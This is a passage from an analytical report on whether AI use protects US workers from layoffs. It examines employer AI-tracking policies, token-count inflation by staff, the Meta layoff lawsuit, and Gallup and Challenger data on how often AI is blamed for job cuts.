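
Burleigh describes similar policies at other companies. KPMG, another large professional services firm, began grading employees on its AI goals in 2026 performance reviews. Since 2025, Ring, Amazon's home-security business, has required applicants for promotion to explain in writing how they use AI. A written account is harder to fake than a log-in but more open to a manager's interpretation.

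Meta, the owner of Facebook, has been less clear about what it rewards. In November 2025 its head of people, Janelle Gale, told staff that the company would assess their "AI-driven impact" from 2026. HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025) describes this as rewarding people who score highly on AI use. Burleigh says employees must show that they used AI to get results or built tools that improved productivity. eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) reported in early February that the policy was fully active. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company's revised review programme, which uses a new system called Checkpoint, put more emphasis on "rewarding outstanding performance".

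When Gallup finished its survey on 19 February 2026, Accenture had only just begun recording log-ins, and the new appraisal rules at KPMG and Meta applied to a year that was seven weeks old. Coinbase and IgniteTech dismissed people early enough to appear in the survey, but IgniteTech replaced only hundreds, while Gallup's figures imply that roughly 6.7 million people were laid off. If employers selected people by AI use often enough to affect Gallup's results, they must have done so mostly through managers' informal judgement or under policies that attracted little attention. The published policies could have more effect on later surveys. If they do, the gap in layoffs between non-users and users should grow fastest at employers that track AI use.

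### Inflated usage figures

Employees have already gamed these measures in the way Harter feared. Some companies count tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard of token use unprompted. Munis (2026) reports that it covered more than 85,000 employees and gave the top users titles such as "Token Legend". Fortune (2026) puts total use at more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 24 million per employee per day. That daily figure is roughly as much text as 180 novels, so AI must have processed most of it without anyone reading it, and a count like this mainly measures how long people leave the software running.

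Amazon told employees that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times they thought managers were watching it anyway. Fortune (2026) reported in July that both companies had dropped their internal tracking after employees used AI for useless tasks. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

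Workers seem to inflate their AI use as much from fear of looking idle as from ambition. An engineer at Microsoft told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that they inflated their token use to avoid being seen as a low user, not to reach the top of the leaderboard. DORA, a research group that studies software teams, calls such behaviour "productivity theater" and points out that a token count measures the input to work rather than its output.

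Gallup's data are harder to interpret when workers use AI just to be counted as users. A technology worker who opens a chatbot once a month just to register on the employer's dashboard meets the monthly threshold, as does someone who uses AI to do better work. If the employer keeps the first worker because of that recorded use, appearing to use AI has protected a job, but only for as long as the employer tracks use.

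Gallup's raw shares show no clear advantage for heavy AI users over light ones, which is some evidence against the idea that employers rank people by how much they use AI. Employers might instead single out people who barely use it.

### What hiring can show

Employers who prefer AI users when cutting staff would probably also prefer them when hiring. Researchers can test for a hiring preference by sending employers pairs of applications that are identical except that one, chosen at random, lists AI skills, and then counting the replies. Because the choice is random, differences in role or ability can't explain the result. Applications that list AI skills seem likely to get more replies, since The Spokesman-Review reports that employers already screen candidates for fluency with AI.

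Even a large advantage in hiring would not prove that AI use protects people from layoffs. One line on a CV can count for a lot when a recruiter knows little about an applicant, but a manager deciding whom to lay off may have seen the person's work for years. Many layoffs remove whole teams, whatever skills their members have. Listing AI skills on an application is also not the same as using AI every week.

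An advantage in hiring could produce a gap like Gallup's by itself, because people who find work leave the laid-off group. If AI skills made job seekers 1.5 times as likely to find work in any given month, non-users would be about 1.5 times as likely to be in that group, even if layoff rates were equal. Gallup's raw ratio for the whole workforce is 1.6. Learning to use AI would still be worthwhile in that case, but it would help people find their next job rather than keep their current one.

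### The lawsuit against Meta

A lawsuit over Meta's May 2026 layoffs could reveal how a large employer chose whom to cut. The company laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Twenty-six current and former employees sued in federal court in California on 13 July. Fortune (2026) reports that all 26 had taken protected leave, such as medical or parental leave, and had requested or received accommodations for a disability. According to *Wave of the Future* (Black, 2026), the plaintiffs accuse Meta of selecting people with internal AI systems that made no allowance for disability or time on leave.

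The plaintiffs allege that employees' own use of AI was only one of several criteria. HR Grapevine (2026) lists token consumption and "AI-native" ratings among them, alongside performance ratings and productivity metrics. Finet's *Meta Faces First AI‑Driven Layoff Lawsuit Over Medical and Family Leave Bias* describes a stronger allegation, that Checkpoint used AI adoption as its primary metric. The plaintiffs also allege that many employees' scores fell sharply after they returned from holiday or leave.

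The plaintiffs argue that people on leave couldn't use AI, so their low token counts weren't evidence of how they worked. They don't claim that Meta punished people who refused to use AI. Someone who took three months' leave but otherwise used AI as much as their colleagues would finish the year with 25% fewer tokens. They would also have written fewer documents and less code. If Meta counted documents or code when choosing whom to lay off, leave would be a confounder, because it would lower AI use and raise the risk of layoff even if Meta never looked at AI use.

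Meta denies the allegations. According to Wiessner in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*, the company says that people made all the decisions and that it did not use employees' AI usage to identify whom to lay off or to review performance. Black quotes a Meta human resources director's declaration that business leaders applied "documented, neutral criteria". The denial about performance reviews is hard to reconcile with the November 2025 memo, unless Meta means that it assessed what people achieved with AI and not how much they used it.

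On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused to pause the layoffs. The plaintiffs could not show how Meta had chosen whom to lay off because, Orrick wrote, "they were not in the rooms where it happened". Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports that Orrick nevertheless found "serious questions going to the merits" of their claims. Arbitration, a private alternative to court, could later put right most of the harm they described. The exception was losing a work visa, so Orrick ordered Meta to explain how it had selected four plaintiffs whose visas it sponsored.

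The plaintiffs' prospects in court had worsened by the next hearing, on 24 August. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that Orrick said they were unlikely to win a longer-lasting order preserving their jobs. Orrick did not think the evidence so far showed that they would probably succeed, and said their claims seemed better suited to arbitration.

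In arbitration they can still ask for an independent audit of the layoffs. Finet says the auditor would examine what information went into the selection and how much each item counted, then recalculate the scores without the effects of leave. That could show whether Meta selected people by AI use, but the arbitration would be confidential, so the public might never learn the answer. The audit also couldn't explain Gallup's finding, because Meta made these layoffs three months after the survey.

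### Legal risks and older workers

An employer that chose whom to keep by AI use could break the law even if it applied the same rule to everyone. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* explains that federal civil rights law forbids neutral selection criteria that have an unjustified "disparate impact", meaning that they harm a protected group more than others. New California rules also forbid automated decision systems that have this effect on the basis of disability or sex. Employers also can't count protected leave against anyone in a layoff. These restrictions give employers a reason not to rank staff by raw token counts, or at least not to admit doing so.

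Federal law also protects workers aged 40 and over from age discrimination, and older workers use AI less. *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, a research brief from Boston College, cites a survey in which 18% of workers aged 50 to 64 used generative AI, much lower than the share of workers in their thirties and forties. That survey is now old, and Makridis's more recent figures suggest a smaller difference, with frequent AI use about four percentage points lower among workers twenty years older.

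If an employer laid off workers for using AI too little, the harm to older workers would depend on how much AI use the employer required. Suppose 30% of a company's 35-year-olds and 26% of its 55-year-olds are frequent users, and the company lays off people at random from the rest. The 55-year-olds' risk would be only about 6% higher. The difference could be much larger at a technology company where nearly everyone uses AI. If 10% of younger staff and 20% of older staff used AI less than monthly, and the company laid off people at random from only that group, older workers would face twice the risk.

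Two current age-discrimination cases do not depend on how much the older workers used AI. In one, job applicants aged 40 and over accuse Workday, which makes human resources software, of using algorithms that screened them out unfairly. Workday denies this. In the other, Gizmodo reports, a former Meta employee alleges that the company targeted older workers in its 2025 layoffs and labelled the employee a low performer despite consistently strong reviews.

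Older workers who don't want to learn a new tool may also leave before anyone lays them off. The Boston College brief used the government's household survey to track people aged 55 and over for a year at a time. Before ChatGPT, those in jobs with high AI exposure were less likely to stop working than those in other jobs, but the difference has since shrunk. For computer programmers, the predicted chance of being out of work a year later rose from 8.7% to 11.1%, while for painters it barely changed.

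In exposed jobs, the increase was in unemployment, with no comparable increase in people leaving the labour force. If older workers were mainly retiring to avoid AI, more of them should have stopped looking for work, so layoffs or workers quitting to look for a different job fit the data better. But the brief measures exposure to AI rather than workers' use of it, so it can't show whether the programmers who lost their jobs were the ones who avoided AI.

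## Weighing what workers and employers say caused the layoffs

Few employers have explained how they chose whom to lay off, but many have said why they cut jobs, and Gallup asked laid-off workers why they lost theirs. The answers appear to differ widely. In Gallup's February 2026 survey, 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason. Jim Harter of Gallup found the workers' answers the most surprising part of the survey, saying, "They didn't just blame AI." In May, employers named AI as the reason for 40% of the job cuts they announced. The Spokesman-Review calls the difference a disconnect between workers and executives.

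Most of the gap disappears when both figures cover the same period and the same kind of job loss.

### How Gallup got 1%

Gallup asked people who were out of work because of a layoff to describe the main reason in their own words. The trade site Human Resources Director (HRD) lists the most common answers as restructuring (15%), cost-cutting (11%) and economic conditions (11%). Together with AI, these add up to 38%, so most people gave another answer, such as the elimination of their role.

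One per cent of 660 people is about seven. With so few people, the true share could easily be half or twice as large, but it is unlikely to be above 3% or 4%, even allowing for weighting.

The question's wording probably kept down the share of workers who named AI. People answering an open question give whatever comes to mind first, and more of them might have picked AI from a list. Gallup also asked for the main reason, which leaves out anyone who thought AI played a smaller part.

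### How Challenger counts job cuts

The 40% comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help laid-off staff find new work. Every month it adds up the job cuts US-based employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. Its *Challenger Report* (2026) for May attributes 38,579 of 97,006 cuts to AI, the most in any month since the firm began tracking that reason in 2023.

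May was an unusual month, but later reports provide enough data to calculate the share of job cuts attributed to AI for the rest of the year up to November, the latest month available. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) gives the November figures, and the same publication's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) gives the July totals.

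| Period in 2026 | Announced cuts citing AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January to May | 87,714 | 22% |
| May alone | 38,579 | 40% |
| June and July | 24,999 | 32% |
| August to October | 8,688 | 6% |
| October alone | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 142,393 | 21% |

If Gallup had published in November, reporters would have compared its 1% with October's 3% and found little disconnect to write about.

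The count varies widely from month to month because a few large employers can dominate it. In November the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and named AI among its reasons. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives 16,807 cuts for consumer products that month and 15,790 for Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters. The company's plan probably makes up most of both numbers. If Challenger filed it under AI, one employer could account for most of November's AI total, even though many of those jobs will remain for years and some may never be cut. The exchange operator CME Group (2026) also urges caution with the count, partly because it doesn't separate near-term cuts from later ones.

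### Putting the two figures on the same basis

Four-fifths of Gallup's laid-off group lost their jobs in the year before February 2026, so employers' figures for 2025 are a much better comparison than those for May 2026. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) attributes to AI 54,694 of the 1,170,821 cuts that employers announced in the first eleven months of that year, or 4.7%. Huge cuts to the federal workforce inflated the total, but leaving out government raises AI's share only to about 6%. So the difference in period explains most of the gap between 40% and 1%.

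Gallup and Challenger also count different layoffs. Gallup's group includes anyone out of work after a layoff from any kind of employer, while Challenger counts only cuts that an employer announced. *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Oxford Economics that 1.5 to 1.8 million American workers lose their jobs in any given month. Over eleven months that is roughly 18 million people, about 15 times the number of announced cuts.

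| Measure | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Announced cuts, May 2026 | 40% |
| Announced cuts, January to November 2025 | 4.7% |
| Announced AI cuts as a share of all job losses, January to November 2025 | 0.3% |
| Laid-off workers who named AI, February 2026 | 1% |

Measured against all job losses, workers blamed AI about three times as often as employers did. This ratio is rough, because the 1% of laid-off workers who blamed AI is only about seven people, and the employer figures miss small firms that replace someone with software without announcing it. But there is no sign in these figures that workers were overlooking a cause that employers openly acknowledged. Even the record 38,579 cuts that employers attributed to AI in May 2026 would be only about 2% of a month's layoffs and discharges, based on the official March count of 1.9 million.

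The wording still differs somewhat. Human Resources Director adds together the cuts Challenger attributes to AI and to economic conditions to get a combined share, which suggests that Challenger assigns each cut a single reason. If so, cuts announced with a mention of both AI and weak sales might count entirely as AI, while a worker laid off by the same company could reasonably tell Gallup that the main reason was weak sales.

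A repeat of Gallup's survey might not show much change either. Employers cited AI for more than twice as many cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. If the share of workers citing AI also doubled, to 2%, about 13 people out of 660 would cite it instead of seven, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Whether workers know AI's part

James and Pendell caution that the 1% may miss cases where AI influenced a restructuring but no one told the people who lost their jobs. HRD adds that such decisions rarely come up in exit conversations. It also reports that blaming AI for layoffs can expose employers to legal trouble and damage their reputation, which gives them a motive to keep quiet.

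AI's role in a layoff is much more visible to the worker in some cases than in others. A translator who spends a year correcting machine translations and then loses the job will probably guess the cause. A marketing assistant whose company cuts staff to pay for AI probably won't, because no software has taken over any of the assistant's work. The same is true when managers cut a team because they expect AI to do its work in two years.

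Restructuring and cost-cutting together made up 26% of the answers. If AI was the real main reason behind a quarter of those, its true share would be about 7.5% instead of 1%, and if it was behind all of them, 27%. Gallup has no evidence on where in that range the true share falls. Companies restructured and cut costs long before chatbots, so the top of the range is not believable, but several per cent is quite possible.

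### Whether employers blame AI for ordinary cuts

Oxford Economics argued in January 2026 that employers overstate AI's part. It suspected some firms of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story", because investors would rather hear about new technology than about weak demand or having hired too many people. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, makes a related criticism. He says that AI gets the blame in the headline, but in the announcement itself the company usually says only that it expects AI to cover the work, and he describes such companies as "just hoping" that it will.

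An employer that cuts jobs in the hope that AI will do the work may be telling the truth when it gives AI as the reason. If a company lays off 200 support staff because it believes a chatbot will handle their calls, AI did cause the layoffs, even if the chatbot fails and the company has to hire people again. But the company's announcement can't prove that AI was able to do the work.

Oxford Economics also pointed out that growth in output per worker had recently slowed, when it should have sped up if AI were replacing workers on a large scale. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director in October that the labour data did not show AI replacing workers en masse either. These are good arguments against mass replacement, but they are not evidence that employers are misreporting their reasons. The cuts that employers blamed on AI in 2025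 came to about 0.03% of American jobs, so AI could have caused all of them without visibly affecting national productivity or employment.

Challenger's own totals are a better hint of relabelling. Between the first eleven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, the cuts that employers attributed to AI rose by about 88,000. Technology companies cited AI more than any other industry, yet their total cuts for all reasons rose by only about 25,000. If, say, two-thirds of the extra AI cuts were in technology, the industry's cuts for other reasons must have fallen by more than 30,000. That could be because those other reasons became less common, or because technology companies began to say "AI" where they used to say "restructuring".

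Investors may not reward such announcements for long. Cappelli describes research on an earlier period when companies announced layoffs because the news raised their share prices, but never made the cuts. The announcements stopped raising prices once investors noticed these "phantom layoffs".

If employers are blaming AI for cuts they made for other reasons, AI's true share of announced cuts would be below the reported 21% for 2026. This would have little effect on Gallup's 1%, which is based on what workers said, mostly about layoffs that happened before employers began citing AI more often.

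### Being replaced by AI and being cut for not using it

Even if everyone knew exactly why each layoff had happened and reported it honestly, the figures couldn't show whether using AI protects a job, because "AI replaced my job" and "my employer cut me for not using AI" are different claims. The translator in the example above lost a job to AI while using it every day. Another worker might be an engineer dismissed for refusing to use a coding assistant. Both might tell Gallup that AI was the cause, but only the engineer's case supports the idea that AI use protects workers.

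Both sets of reasons also explain why a company cut jobs, but not how it chose whom to cut. If a company lost its largest customer and then kept the programmers who worked fastest with AI, both sets of figures would count its layoffs under economic conditions.

Of every 100 laid-off workers, 62 did not use AI. If non-users had been no more likely than anyone else to be laid off, there would have been only 38 of them alongside the 38 other laid-off workers. So if not using AI caused the whole raw gap, it caused about 24 of every 100 layoffs. The 1% of laid-off workers who mentioned AI is useful as a comparison because it is far below the 24% that this causal reading would require.

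If the causal reading is right, nearly all of those 24 must have been unaware of the real cause or described it in other words. That is possible, since managers rarely explain why they picked one person over another, and someone who fell behind colleagues with better tools may have heard only about "performance". But the workers' own answers do not support that reading. Gallup could learn more by asking laid-off people whether colleagues in the same role kept their jobs, and what they think made the difference.

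The 1% doesn't show that using AI is safe, either. If AI had been replacing many of the people who worked with it, frequent users should have been over-represented among the laid-off, but their share was about what one would expect from the dates of the layoffs.

### What workers fear

Like Hartley and colleagues, Gallup found more fear of job loss among workers who use AI more. *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, by Makridis, covers four rounds of Gallup's panel between 2023 and early 2026. In most rounds, 3% to 4% of all workers thought it very likely that new technology, automation or AI would eliminate their job within five years. The share was more than twice as high among frequent AI users as among less frequent users in most rounds, and the gap reached 6.7 percentage points in 2024.

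Other questions produce much higher figures. In early 2026, about 19% of workers thought they were at least somewhat likely to lose their job. In September, Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) found that 27% worried that technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* (2026) describes this as a new high. The 27% doesn't conflict with the 3% to 4%, because workers can worry that something could happen without thinking it very likely within five years.

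Makridis suggests that frequent users of AI worry more because they watch it do parts of their job, while people who rarely use it seldom have to think about being replaced. Frequent users also tend to work in occupations where AI can do more of the tasks, and workers in those occupations are generally more fearful. That difference in fear began to widen in early 2026.

Management seems to matter as well. The link between frequent use and fear was 6.8 points weaker among workers who gave their workplace the highest rating for respect, and 11.1 points weaker among those who felt their organisation cared about their wellbeing. These results held when Makridis followed the same workers over time, so they don't simply reflect anxious people ending up in badly run companies. Good management made little difference to this fear among infrequent users.

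Causation could also run the other way, with people who fear for their jobs taking up AI to become harder to replace. Following the same person over time doesn't rule this out, because fear and AI use would still rise together.

*The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026) consistently finds a positive link between frequent AI use and fear, but its estimates of the size range from about 3 to 12.9 percentage points, depending on the model.

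Workers' fears are weak evidence about layoffs that have already happened. The panel asked about the next five years, most of which haven't passed. Workers know things about their own tasks that economists can't observe, so their expectations deserve some weight, but those expectations may also reflect the news they read. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) suggests that AI may be lowering Americans' confidence before it has taken their jobs.

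Workers' fears also far exceed the current pace of job loss. If AI were the main cause of 1% of layoffs and discharges, it would eliminate about 1.1 million jobs in five years at the March 2026 rate, or 0.7% of American employment. The share of workers who think their own job is very likely to be eliminated is about five times that. Those workers could still be right if AI starts replacing people much faster.

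Workers' fear of losing their jobs to AI could distort Gallup's layoff comparison, but only very slightly. If frequent AI users leave early because of this fear, fewer of them will be around to be laid off, and AI use will look more protective than it is. Makridis found that people who thought AI might eliminate their jobs were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be looking for another one. Even at the top of the estimated range, with this fear 12.9 points more common among frequent users, only about one extra frequent user in 200 would be job-hunting because of it.
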